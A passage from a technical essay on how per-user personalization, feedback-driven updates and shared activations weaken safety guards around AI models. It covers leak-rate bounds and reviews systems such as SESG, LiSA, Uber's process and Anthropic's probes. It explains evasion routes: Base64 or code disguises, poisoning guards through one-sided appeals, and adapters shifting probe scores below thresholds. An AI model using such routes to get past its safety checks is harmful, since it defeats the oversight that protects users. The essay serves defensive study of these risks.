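The sum is largest when B contains exactly the texts that personalization has made more likely. Adding up those increases over all possible texts gives a quantity called the total variation distance, TV(P_u, P_0). Probabilities sum to 1, so the decreases have the same total, and the distance limits a fall in the leak rate as well as a rise. Hence

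|L_u − L_0| ≤ TV(P_u, P_0)

The same bound holds for a randomized guard if each harmful text is weighted by its probability of passing. But the bound is a poor guide in practice because it uses no information about which texts are in B. Suppose an adapter teaches the assistant to open every reply with the user's first name, which it never did before. No new reply matches any old one, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound allows any leak rate. Yet the change is harmless, and a sensible guard would treat the new replies like the old ones.

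Developers are more likely to measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, because they can estimate it from the probabilities that the two models assign to each token. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, connects the two:

TV(P_u, P_0) ≤ √(D(P_u, P_0) / 2)

Here D is the divergence between whole outputs, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). A divergence of 0.02 nats gives √0.01 = 0.1, so the leak rate could still change by up to 10 percentage points. An assistant that starts with a leak rate of 0.01% could therefore end up leaking about 10% of the time without exceeding the limit. A total of 0.02 nats is also very small for a whole response, because divergence accumulates over tokens. A 200-token response reaches it at an average of only 0.0001 nats per token. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total is 2 nats, and the limit from Pinsker's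 inequality rises to 100%.

Part of that looseness comes from ignoring how rare leaks were to begin with. A sharper limit comes from sorting every output into one of two outcomes, inside B or outside it. The divergence between these two-outcome distributions cannot exceed the full divergence, so

L_u ln(L_u / L_0) + (1 − L_u) ln((1 − L_u) / (1 − L_0)) ≤ D(P_u, P_0)

With L_0 = 0.01% and a divergence of 0.02 nats, this allows L_u to rise to about 0.63%, which is far below 10% but still 63 times the starting rate. Personalization can produce this rise by making every text in B about 63 times as likely and everything else slightly less likely. Leaks can increase this much while the assistant's average behaviour changes little because they are such a small part of what it writes.

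A limit on the relative change of each text would be much more useful. If no text becomes more than c times as likely, then P_u(x) ≤ c × P_0(x) for every x in B, and adding these up gives

L_u ≤ c × L_0

If personalization makes no response more than twice as likely (c = 2), an initial leak rate of 0.01% could at most double. But a value for c is hard to establish. Suppose personalization never makes any token more than 1% more likely at the same point in the same text. Over 500 tokens, those increases can multiply to 1.01^500, or about 145. Real fine-tuning can raise the probability of the first few tokens of a response by far more than 1%, and Li and colleagues found the largest shift in those tokens. An opening that a model almost never used before can become hundreds of times as likely.

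### A twentyfold rise with the same guard

Suppose personalization raises the harmful-output rate h from 0.1% to 2% while the guard's miss rate m stays at 10%. For every million responses, the number of harmful ones rises from 1,000 to 20,000, and the number the guard misses rises from 100 to 2,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses written | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Blocked by the guard | 900 | 18,000 |
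| Reaching the user | 100 | 2,000 |
| Leak rate with the guard | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Leak rate without it | 0.1% | 2% |

The leak rate has risen twentyfold, although the guard has not changed and still catches nine harmful responses in ten. Without it, the leak rate would be ten times higher. It now stops 18,000 harmful responses per million, up from 900. But the personalized assistant with the guard leaks twice as much as the original assistant did without one. To bring the leak rate back to 0.01%, the guard would have to miss only one harmful response in 200.

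These numbers are invented, but Zhang and colleagues measured a rise almost as large in one Llama model's compliance with harmful requests. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) also found that LoRA training on sentiment labels, news topics or maths problems made Llama-2-7B-Chat considerably less safe.

In the twentyfold example, suppose every harmful text becomes 20 times as likely and the probabilities of all harmless texts fall by the same percentage. Then c = 20, and the relative bound gives the new leak rate exactly. The total variation bound allows a rise of 1.9 percentage points, ten times the actual rise of 0.19 points. The divergence is only about 0.04 nats per response, from which Pinsker's inequality would allow a rise of 14 points. A developer who monitored only the average divergence from the original model might not be alarmed by 0.04 nats.

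If the extra harmful responses are also harder to recognise, m rises too, and the leak rate grows more than twentyfold.

### One guard to test and maintain

A company with a million users may have a million slightly different generators, and it cannot test each one thoroughly. Testing a sample is of limited help, given how much Fraser and colleagues' results varied with the random seed alone. But all users share an isolated guard, so the company can test it once. If the guard blocks 950 of 1,000 labelled harmful texts, it will block those 950 for every user. Its catch rate may still differ from 95% for some users, because each user's assistant may write a different mix of harmful texts.

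A guard's mistakes are also easier to investigate when it never trains on user data. If the operator records the guard's version, policy and threshold with each verdict, an engineer can reproduce a disputed decision using only those records, the request and the response. The engineer doesn't have to load the user's adapter or look through their memories, which is also better for privacy.

A separate guard is also quicker to repair. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) argues that keeping safety components apart from the main model allows "independent development and rapid updates", for instance when someone discovers a new vulnerability. Training safety into the generator mixes it with the model's general ability to follow instructions, so a repair can require complete retraining. Personalization makes this worse, because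 per-user adapters fitted to the old base model may not suit the new one. Developers can replace a separate guard without changing those adapters.

The guard also does not change what the generator has learned about its user. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) points out that a filter such as Llama Guard 3 does not influence generation, and describes such filters as a supplement to a model's own safety training rather than a replacement for it. The twentyfold example supports that view, since the guard's usefulness depends on the generator keeping h low.

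Sharing one guard has drawbacks. *Safety Beyond the Interface* notes that each check requires a separate run of the guard model. Because B is the same for everyone, a harmful text that passes for one user passes for all of them, so someone who finds a reliable way to phrase a harmful answer can share it. Guards that differed between users would fail on different texts, but they would be much harder to test.

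### Apple's adapters and guardrails

Apple shipped a system with a similar division. Its Foundation Models framework gives app developers access to an on-device language model of about 3 billion parameters. At its introduction, the framework included built-in guardrails against harmful input and output and a toolkit for training adapters (Apple, 2025). These were LoRA adapters, according to the toolkit's guide, Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*.

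An app could set the adapter and the guardrails separately. Crosley's *Foundation Models Custom Adapters* (2026) quotes Apple's reference for a function that loaded the model with one argument for the adapter and another for the guardrails. The independent *Foundation Models Custom Adapter Reference* lists the same function, but Apple's current reference page, *SystemLanguageModel*, no longer does. That page still lists the guardrails as a separate setting, now paired with a "use case", and defines them as controls that flag sensitive content in the model's input and output.

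Because the adapter and the guardrails had separate settings, a developer could replace an adapter without changing the guardrail setting, but the adapter may still have affected the guard's calculations. Apple mentions "maintaining a multilingual adapter" for its guardrail models, which suggests that it built them by adapting a larger model. If the apps used the same base model, the guard was isolated only as long as the system ran it without the app's adapter.

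Developers trained each adapter to give the model skills specific to an app, not to an individual user. They used 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and 5,000 or more for a complex one, and people using the app downloaded the version that matched their device. Apple's framework is therefore a precedent for keeping custom weights and safety checks separate, but not for doing so with millions of personal adapters. Apple also told developers to evaluate each adapter for safety, so it evidently thought such testing was still necessary with the guardrails in place.

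The guardrails did not meet every premise of the isolation argument either. Developers can choose between default and permissive settings, as Apple documents for its Python version of the framework. A reply in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* adds that the guardrails "are influenced by locale", the user's language and region. Both settings apply to groups, so verdicts can differ between users without an adapter changing them. Memories are a bigger concern because the guardrails screen an app's instructions and tool calls as well as prompts and responses, according to WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, a summary of an Apple developer session. If an app put stored facts about a user in its instructions, the guard would receive them too, and they could affect its verdicts if it judged them together with the request.

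Updates to a shared guard can reach many apps at once. The February 2026 entry in Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists improved guardrails that are less likely to block harmless content. Later, in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer complained that requests that had worked a couple of weeks earlier had begun producing guardrail errors around the release of version 26.5 of Apple's operating systems. This is one developer's report, and nobody has verified the cause, but a change in the guardrails is more plausible because Apple's reference lists no new language model for 26.5.

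Apple has since dropped adapters. A reply in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* reads "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27", the 2026 generation of Apple's operating systems. According to the toolkit page, version 26.0.0 is the last release and is incompatible with OS 27. Developers who want a custom-trained model can instead connect a different language model to the framework. But Apple documents the guardrails as a setting of its own on-device model, so those developers may have to supply a guard themselves.

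## Guards updated on user feedback

Users notice a guard's false alarms before its developer does, and many complain. If the developer ignores the complaints, the guard will keep blocking the same harmless responses. But acting on the complaints lets users influence the guard's verdicts, through its weights φ, its threshold t, or the policy and other text in its prompt.

### Weights, thresholds and prompts

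The most obvious way to update a guard on user feedback is to retrain it. The developer fine-tunes the guard on the texts that users reported, using the users' own labels, so a blocked response that its reader calls harmless becomes a "safe" example. Each report then has some influence on the guard's weights φ, and therefore on how the guard classifies texts that nobody reported. Because all users share these weights, one person's complaints can change what reaches everyone else.

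User feedback can change a guard without any training, by moving the threshold above which it blocks a response. Suppose an assistant raises a user's threshold by 0.02 each time they overrule a block. The threshold starts at 0.5, so after 20 overruled blocks it is 0.9, and a response that scores 0.88 now goes through. The same threshold applies to every topic, so overruling 20 blocks on song lyrics also makes the guard more permissive about weapons.

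The developer can also turn feedback into text for the guard's prompt. The system might store a rule ("questions about medication doses are acceptable here") or the reported cases with their corrected labels, and add to the prompt whichever ones resemble the text the guard is classifying. This is more selective than changing a threshold, but it has the same effect as pasting a user's memories into the guard's input. One stored rule can affect many later verdicts, starting with the next request. Users can influence the guard this way without changing φ, so a developer who checked only φ would miss it.

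### Why reports mostly ask for fewer blocks

In the earlier case of 1,000 responses, the guard blocked 38, 18 of them harmful, and missed 2 other harmful responses. A user who appeals every block and reports neither miss supplies 38 "safe" labels. Eighteen of these labels (47%) are wrong, and all 18 would train the guard to be more permissive.

This user may be sincere. They never saw the blocked responses, so they have little reason to think any were harmful. Someone who asked for a harmful response and got it has no reason to complain.

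Accurate reports can mislead a developer too. If the user appealed only the 20 false alarms, every label would be correct, but the developer would have no "unsafe" labels. A developer who chose the threshold that minimizes reported errors would then set it to 1, where the guard blocks nothing. Reported errors would fall from 20 to 0, while harmful responses reaching the user would rise from 2 to 20.

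One-sided errors do far more damage than random ones. Let q be the probability that careful reviewers would call a given text unsafe. If reporters get labels wrong at random, at a rate r in both directions, the probability of an "unsafe" label becomes

q′ = (1 − r)q + r(1 − q)

which rearranges to q′ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(q − ½). As long as r is below one half, q′ is above one half exactly when q is. With enough data, a guard trained on these labels would still put the boundary in the right place. But if reporters call unsafe texts safe at rate r and never make the opposite mistake, then

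q′ = (1 − r)q

and a text looks unsafe only if q is greater than 1 / (2(1 − r)). At r = 0.2 that means a q above 0.625, and at r = 0.4 above 0.83. From r = 0.5 upwards, no text qualifies. For the user who appeals everything, r is 1.

Experiments with noisy labels can therefore be too reassuring. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a guard with 395 million parameters lost only 0.81 F1 points for every 10% of its training labels corrupted, and still scored 80.56 with 30% corrupted. Such robustness probably depends on the errors including both safe examples labeled unsafe and unsafe examples labeled safe.

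Pooling reports from many users reduces each person's share of the labels, but it does not remove a bias that most users share. The thumbs-up data in the GPT-4o update came from many people and still seems to have favoured flattery. To correct the bias, the developer needs reviewers to read responses that the guard released, which is slow. In the invented case, a reviewer would read about 480 released responses to find each miss, whereas more than half of the appeals correctly identify a false alarm.

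Some reports are deliberate attacks. *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview of how people attack deployed classifiers, says model skewing is the most common data poisoning its author observes. In model skewing, attackers contaminate the training data to move the boundary between good and bad in their favour. The overview also describes attackers abusing feedback mechanisms to manipulate a system.

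### What benign training did to three guards

Retraining can damage a guard even when nobody intends harm. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain and colleagues gave their three guards 20 harmful prompts before and after training the guards on Alpaca's everyday instructions. They sorted the outputs by keyword into refusals, harmful answers and ambiguous outputs that were neither.

| Guard | Refusals, before → after | Harmful answers, before → after | Ambiguous, before → after |
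|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 15% → 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% → 15% | 5% → 10% | 90% → 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 0% → 5% | 65% → 90% |

Granite Guardian refused 17 of the 20 prompts before training and none afterward. Its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts had been clearly separate, but training reduced the distance between them to zero. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a guard's ability to recognize harm is concentrated in a few internal directions, which makes the guard efficient but easy to break. In Granite Guardian, 77% of the change at the final layer was in the directions they had linked to safety.

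The collapse is weaker evidence about feedback than it seems. With 20 prompts, each output is worth 5 points, so Llama Guard's rise from one refusal to three could be chance. The keyword test also suits a chatbot better than a guard, whose job is to output a label. It counted 18 of the unmodified Llama Guard's 20 outputs as ambiguous, probably because its keywords did not match the guard's normal verdicts. The larger problem is that Alpaca teaches a model to follow instructions, so a guard trained on it may stop answering with a verdict. A developer using feedback would train on texts labelled safe or unsafe, which this experiment did not try.

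In a bigger test on four public benchmarks, WildGuard's attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. But this test also appears to measure what WildGuard writes when asked for harmful content, not how well it classifies.

Hossain and colleagues also tried a remedy: they found 32 directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts in the original guard, then penalized changes along those directions during training. With the penalty, Granite Guardian still refused 15 of the 20 prompts after the same training, and WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%. The researchers did not test the penalty on training data written to corrupt the guard, which would be closer to hostile feedback.

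### New attacks on frozen guards

A developer could avoid these problems by never updating the guard, but attacks change. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) disguised each of 100 unsafe prompts in three ways. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard blocked 72% of the original prompts. It blocked 50% when a template split the request into pieces for the chatbot to reassemble, 20% when the request was hidden in program code, and 12% when it was written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. A guard that was never updated would keep missing these disguised prompts as more people learned the techniques.

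Yang and colleagues built a guard that updates itself without user reports. The guard, a small classifier based on GPT-2, measures how far each prompt's internal representation lies from those of its training data. If the distance exceeds a limit, the system treats the prompt as a new kind of attack and trains an adapter on it. Against ten types of attack, the guard reached its best block rate after a median of two updates, and its median F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at 85.

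Every prompt used for those updates was a known attack, so the experiment doesn't show what the guard would learn from strange but harmless text, which users also send. If the system treated such text as an attack, one user could make the guard stricter for everyone by sending enough of it. Looking for unusual text can also miss harmful requests written in ordinary language.

### Sangfor's update loop

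*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, a system for updating guards. Since April 2026 it has been the main way of updating the 1.7-billion-parameter guard sold by Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Each round of SESG produces a new version of the guard.

A round begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm a threat that the guard handles badly. They learn of threats from customers, their own test attacks, research papers and security forums. The software also flags clusters of unfamiliar conversations for them to review. After confirming a threat, they write a description of it and collect at least 30 examples.

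From this evidence, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. If the threat is a new disguise, such as rewriting requests in classical Chinese, the models work out rules for the disguise and apply them to requests that Sangfor has already labelled. If the threat is a new kind of harm, such as help with gambling, the models imitate the examples they were given and also write harmless requests on the same subject, because otherwise the guard could do well in training by blocking the whole subject.

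The next stage checks the format and label of every example and runs the deployed guard on each one eight times. It keeps the hard examples, which the guard got wrong at least once or judged with an average confidence of 0.8 or less. Training on these alone would overcorrect, because most of them come from the class the guard handles badly. The system therefore adds some easy examples, taking more from the class the guard handles well. In the gambling round, training on the hard examples alone gave an F1 of 90.1, and training on the mixture gave 98.6.

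SESG then trains a new guard from the base model, using the examples it has kept from every round. Because the new guard doesn't build on the deployed version, Sangfor can discard a bad round completely. The new guard goes into production if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and no more than 5 points below its predecessor on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system writes more examples. If it falls short in some other way, the system adds a stage of reinforcement learning that penalizes misses more heavily than false alarms. After a second failure, staff take over.

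Between April and June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of the 15 threats that required an update. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data. A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old manual process. Ming and colleagues give F1 scores for six of the threats. The "best frozen guard" is whichever of eight open guards scored highest on that threat.

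| Threat | Sangfor's guard in March | Best frozen guard | AdaptiveGuard | Sangfor's guard after six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical-Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 93.4 | 93.6 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 27.1 | 18.8 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 88.8 | 70.1 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 84.2 | 86.4 | 98.2 |
| Role-play framing | 84.1 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
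| Mathematical disguise | 58.0 | 78.4 | 92.5 | 97.0 |

AdaptiveGuard did worst on the two kinds of misinformation. The texts looked ordinary, so its detector did not flag them and it never updated.

The frozen guards' low scores partly reflect different definitions of harm. Sangfor wants to block misinformation about territorial sovereignty, but Llama Guard's developers probably had no reason to cover it. Ming and colleagues also tested three attacks reproduced from other researchers' work. On two of them, the best frozen guard did about as well as Sangfor's latest version, so a frozen guard can evidently remain effective against some attacks for a while. On the third, another attack in classical Chinese, the frozen guard scored 79.4 and Sangfor's scored 94.0.

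SESG is also evidence that repeated retraining need not badly degrade a guard. Over six rounds, Sangfor's guard improved on five of six general benchmarks and lost 0.24 points on the other. Unlike the guards that Hossain and colleagues trained, it was trained on labelled examples in its own format, and the old examples stayed in the training data. The deployment rule compares each version only with the one before, so the guard's score on an earlier threat could fall by up to 5 points in every round without triggering the rule. That didn't happen here, but a fixed minimum score would prevent it.

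A customer can report a failure to Sangfor but does not decide the label. Ming and colleagues kept human confirmation, despite its cost, because it makes the loop "hard to poison". That is reasonable to expect from the design, but their experiments measure how well the guard learns new threats, not how well it resists false evidence.

### Rules learned from user reports

LiSA (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, learns directly from users' corrections. It is designed for guards whose correct verdict depends on where they are deployed. Sharing a client's details with a colleague may be normal in one office and a breach of privacy in another, and no general guard can cover every local rule. LiSA leaves the guard's weights fixed and changes what goes into its prompt.

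During the day, the guard allows or refuses each case, and the system records the mistakes that users report. Overnight, a larger model turns the new reports into at most three general rules, each with the recommendation "allow" or "refuse". One such rule allows sharing public information, even for people in confidential jobs. The system merges rules with similar meanings. Where similar cases have received different labels, it also writes narrower local rules for each label. When a new case arrives, the system retrieves up to two general and two local rules and adds them to the guard's prompt. If no rule is available, the guard decides alone.

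A bad general rule could spoil many later decisions, so LiSA uses one only after enough reports support it. Let s be the number of reports that support a rule and c the number that contradict it. LiSA treats the rule's true accuracy as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. After the reports, the accuracy has the distribution

Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

LiSA takes the 5% quantile of this distribution, the value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability, and uses the rule only if that value is at least 0.55. When nothing contradicts the rule, the quantile is

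0.05^(1/(s + 1))

One confirmation gives 0.05^(1/2), or 0.22, and the rule stays out of the prompt. Twenty give 0.05^(1/21), or 0.87, and the rule goes in. A simple percentage could not separate these cases, because one out of one and twenty out of twenty are both 100%. The rule narrowly fails at four confirmations and first passes at five, with 0.61. If one report contradicts the rule, it needs about seven supporting reports to pass.

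In simulations on three benchmarks, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard, LiSA raised the average F1 from 81.8 to 96.2. Kim and colleagues then flipped each reported label with a probability of 20%. The quantile test protected the guard against these random mistakes, since LiSA still reached 91.7 with the test but only 85.4 without it.

It offers much less protection against one-sided reports. In the simulation, reports came only from cases that the guard had got wrong. These included both misses and false alarms, so a flipped label could make the guard stricter or more permissive. The simulation included no appeals against correct blocks, which make up 18 of the 38 appeals in the example of 1,000 responses. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically noisy.

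The flips were also independent. At a rate of 20%, the chance that five reports are all wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so requiring five confirmations filters out most random errors. But someone who appeals every block can supply five wrong reports in an afternoon. LiSA counts reports rather than people, so twenty appeals from one person produce the same 0.87 as one appeal from each of twenty people.

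The starting counts make this worse. When LiSA creates a new rule, it counts every report from that day with a matching label as support, even if the report is about a different subject. If the day's reports were one user's 38 appeals, any new "allow" rule would start with s = 38 and c = 0. Its quantile would be 0.93, so it would pass immediately.

Local rules don't have to pass the test. They show the guard that similar cases have received different labels, and two reported cases with opposite labels are enough to create them. If one user mistakenly reports that a case should be allowed, and another correctly reports that a similar case should be refused, a permissive rule can end up in the prompt. The guard is also given the number of reports supporting each local rule, and may give little weight to a rule with few.

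An operator could fix part of this by counting each person once per rule and starting the count from reports on the same subject. LiSA also permits a higher threshold for "allow" rules than for "refuse" rules. A threshold of 0.9 would require 28 uncontradicted reports. Kim and colleagues offer separate thresholds as an option but do not claim to have shown that they control the balance between the two kinds of error.

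### Keeping one user from steering the guard

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter process that Uber uses for the guards around its customer-facing agents. Each agent has lists of what users may ask and what it may answer, and a shared language model checks every message against them. Updates mostly change the lists rather than the model's weights. On a test with four kinds of agent, one revision of the allowed list reduced the share of unacceptable messages that got through from 9.9% to 4.7%, with almost no change in false alarms.

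At Uber, new attacks, shifts in what users ask and confirmed classification errors can start an investigation, but they never change the active policy automatically. A separate program groups the errors and drafts a revision, but it cannot alter the labels, approve its own draft or change the production policy. Uber has a stronger model judge unlabelled production messages rather than taking labels directly from users. That model doesn't see the guard's verdict, and independent reviewers settle the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. Under a process like this, one-sided appeals could prompt a review of a case but could not decide its label.

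Evidence from many people should count for more than repeated evidence from one. Facebook took this approach to spam, according to @Scale's *How to utilize user generated feedback to fight spam*. It treated reports as most useful in aggregate and looked for trends in them by place, type of content and method of attack.

Aggregation needs a limit on how much each source can contribute. Suppose 999 users send one report each and one more user sends 500. Without a limit, that user supplies a third of the data. With a limit of three reports per person, their share falls to 0.3%. Pal and colleagues limit how many examples they take from each source and record where each one came from, to reduce the risk that one actor dominates the sample. Such limits are less effective against someone with many accounts.

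Uber tests each draft on three sets of examples that were not used to write it: clear cases that the guard must always get right, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and messages from live traffic. It keeps related conversations, near-duplicates and variants of the same attack on the same side of the split between writing and testing. Otherwise, a user who sent the same misleading message many times could influence both the revision and its test.

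These tests have to be detailed enough to detect a narrow change. Suppose a guard catches 950 of 1,000 harmful test texts, and five of those it catches concern one drug. If a bad update makes it miss all five, its overall catch rate falls only from 95% to 94.5%, even though its catch rate for that drug falls to zero. SESG checks each earlier threat separately, which is better for detecting such a change than a single average would be.

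After a draft passes, someone independent must still approve it. Uber then runs the new policy in the background on a sample of live traffic, without acting on its verdicts, before enforcing it on a limited scale. If the policy causes problems, Uber restores the old version. Pal and colleagues report that in production the guard wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2%. Those figures describe accuracy under normal use, and the evaluation does not include a user trying to corrupt an update.

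Other designs update the guard without human approval. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard that extends its own store of known attacks. If its prompt check misses an attack and its response check catches it, the system saves the prompt as a candidate for the store. This is faster than waiting for approval, and a user cannot make the guard more permissive simply by complaining. But the response check's mistakes can enter the store as evidence that the prompt check missed an attack. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, raises the same concern about DARWIN and BraveGuard, two systems that repeatedly retrain a guard. Both improved their guards on their own benchmarks, but the survey notes that these gains do not show whether the evidence behind the updates is safe.

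A guard updated under Uber's rules is not strictly isolated, because a user's messages can still contribute to a change. But the change has to pass tests on other messages and get a reviewer's approval, and Uber can withdraw the resulting version. These protections depend on many people sharing the guard. If an operator ran LiSA separately for each user of a personal assistant, all the reports about a guard would come from the one person it was supposed to check, with no evidence from other users to pool.

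## Guards that share components with the assistant

A guard that never trains on user data can still lose its isolation if it uses numbers the generator computes, because a user's adapter changes those numbers. Developers build guards that reuse the generator's numbers because such guards need less compute to run.

### What a separate guard costs

A separate guard needs extra computation, memory and time. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the assistant. On a phone, memory may be the tighter limit. A guard with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes, as much as an assistant of the same size. The guard also adds a delay, because it can only start checking a piece of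 text after the assistant has written it.

The generator already computes much of what a guard needs. As the generator processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, carry information about the text's meaning, and a probe uses them to score the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that probes often detect risky interactions earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that work from text.

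Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several ways of reusing the generator's computation. They trained every guard on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking help with biological weapons, and tested the guards on new attacks. For comparison, they trained four separate guards that used 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the generator. They measured accuracy by AUC restricted to false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

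| Guard built on the generator | Extra computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations averaged over the whole prompt | 0.1%* | Below the 0.6% separate guard |
| Probe that scores each token and keeps a running average | 0.1%* | Between the 2% and 9% separate guards |
| Probe on a question about harm added to the prompt | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% separate guards |
| Copy of the generator with its last layer retrained | 4.25%* | About level with the 25% separate guard |

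The figures with asterisks are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. Averaging over the whole prompt works badly because a short dangerous passage gets diluted in a long text. The researchers think the retrained layer does well because it builds on a larger model, which generalizes better to unfamiliar attacks. None of the attackers was targeting these guards, so one who did might succeed more often.

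Anthropic has since tested a probe on real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that checks conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every conversation as the model writes. If the score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the conversation too. The final score is

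z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

This system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run one large classifier on everything. Over a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four systems in the study. Combining the probe with the separate classifier helps because their mistakes are less similar than those of two separate classifiers.

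A probe needs far less computation than a separate guard model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

These are good reasons to use a probe when everyone talks to the same model. Personalization gives each user a different one.

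### Where a user's adapter enters

A guard with its own weights never uses the user's adapter, but LoRA-Guard shares most of its weights with the generator. Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) designed it at Samsung for phones, where a second model may not fit. The phone stores one base model and a small guard adapter. To write a response, it runs the base model with the guard adapter off. To check a text, it switches the adapter on and uses a separate output layer for the harm score. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the guard adds about 10 million parameters, or 20 megabytes at 16 bits each.

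Adding a personal adapter creates a choice that Elesedy and colleagues did not have to make. Where a layer of the base model computes Wx, the guard's pass computes Wx + ΔW_g x, with ΔW_g the guard adapter. If the phone leaves the user's adapter on, the layer computes

Wx + ΔW_u x + ΔW_g x

and x has changed as well, because the earlier layers also used the user's adapter. The guard adapter then works on inputs it never met in training. If the phone switches the user's adapter off for the check, ΔW_u disappears from the calculation and the guard stays isolated.

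A developer could run safety checks on weights changed by per-user training without noticing. Developers often merge a LoRA adapter permanently into the base weights because this makes responses slightly faster. If the phone stores only the merged weights W + ΔW_u, every check uses them. To avoid this, the developer has to keep the user's adapter separate, subtract it before each check, or store a clean copy of the base model, which uses up the memory that LoRA-Guard saved.

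LoRA-Guard is also less reliable than a full guard on unfamiliar text. On BeaverTails, which it was trained on, the 8-billion-parameter version caught 88% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 15% of harmless ones, while Llama Guard 3 caught 52% and wrongly flagged 3%. On an OpenAI moderation dataset that it was not trained on, LoRA-Guard caught 56% and wrongly flagged 51%, while Llama Guard 3 caught 79% and wrongly flagged 17%. Elesedy and colleagues attribute the false alarms to BeaverTails' low threshold for labeling text unsafe.

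*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* describes a guard from Apple that has a similar name but doesn't run the base model a second time. The most accurate version of Disentangled Safety Adapters (DSA) is a 25-million-parameter network that runs beside the generator and takes in its activations at every layer. It adds less than 1% to the generator's computation, whereas a separate guard as large as the generator adds 100%. Its AUC for detecting unsafe responses was 0.93, compared with 0.90 for a separate 25-million-parameter guard and 0.91 for the full-sized one. For detecting invented facts in summaries, DSA had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.61 for the small separate guard.

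The paper writes the guard's verdict as

S(h(x, y | θ) | φ)

where x is the request, y the response and h the generator's activations. A developer can retrain φ without affecting the assistant, but changing θ to θ_u still changes the guard's input. The separation works in one direction only. The same is true of Anthropic's retrained last layer, which takes its input from all the layers below it.

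A probe on the generator's activations has the same weakness, and memory can cause the problem even without an adapter. The activations for a response depend on everything earlier in the generator's prompt, including stored facts about the user. Guo and colleagues found that memories made harmful requests look more like harmless ones inside Qwen3-8B, and this shift could make a probe miss the harmful ones. A developer cannot remove the influence of memory from activations the generator has already computed.

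Adding a separate classifier behind the probe does not restore isolation if the probe's score determines which conversations reach the classifier. Suppose a system like Anthropic's ran on personalized models and sent a conversation to the classifier only when the probe's score was above 0. A harmful response scores 3 on the probe and 2 on the classifier. If a user's adapter lowers the probe's score to −1, the response never reaches the classifier, even though it would still have scored 2 there.

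### How the score moves when the probe does not

A linear probe's score is

w·z + b

where z is the list of activations for a text, w is a list of fixed weights and b is a fixed offset. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose the user's adapter changes the activations for the same text from z to z + Δ. The score becomes

w·(z + Δ) + b = (w·z + b) + w·Δ

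so it moves by w·Δ while w and b stay the same. Only movement along w matters. A large change in the activations at right angles to w leaves the score where it was, and a small one along w can push a harmful text below the threshold.

Different texts can have different values of Δ, and how these values relate to one another affects what goes wrong. Take an invented probe whose scores average 1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group and a threshold of 0. If the scores follow normal distributions, then

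AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, and Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. Here d is 2.

| Change to the scores | AUC | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 16% | 16% |
| Every score falls by 1.5 | 0.92 | 69% | 0.6% |
| The direction from harmless to harmful turns by 30° | 0.89 | 19% | 19% |
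| Each score gets its own random error, with standard deviation 3 | 0.67 | 38% | 38% |

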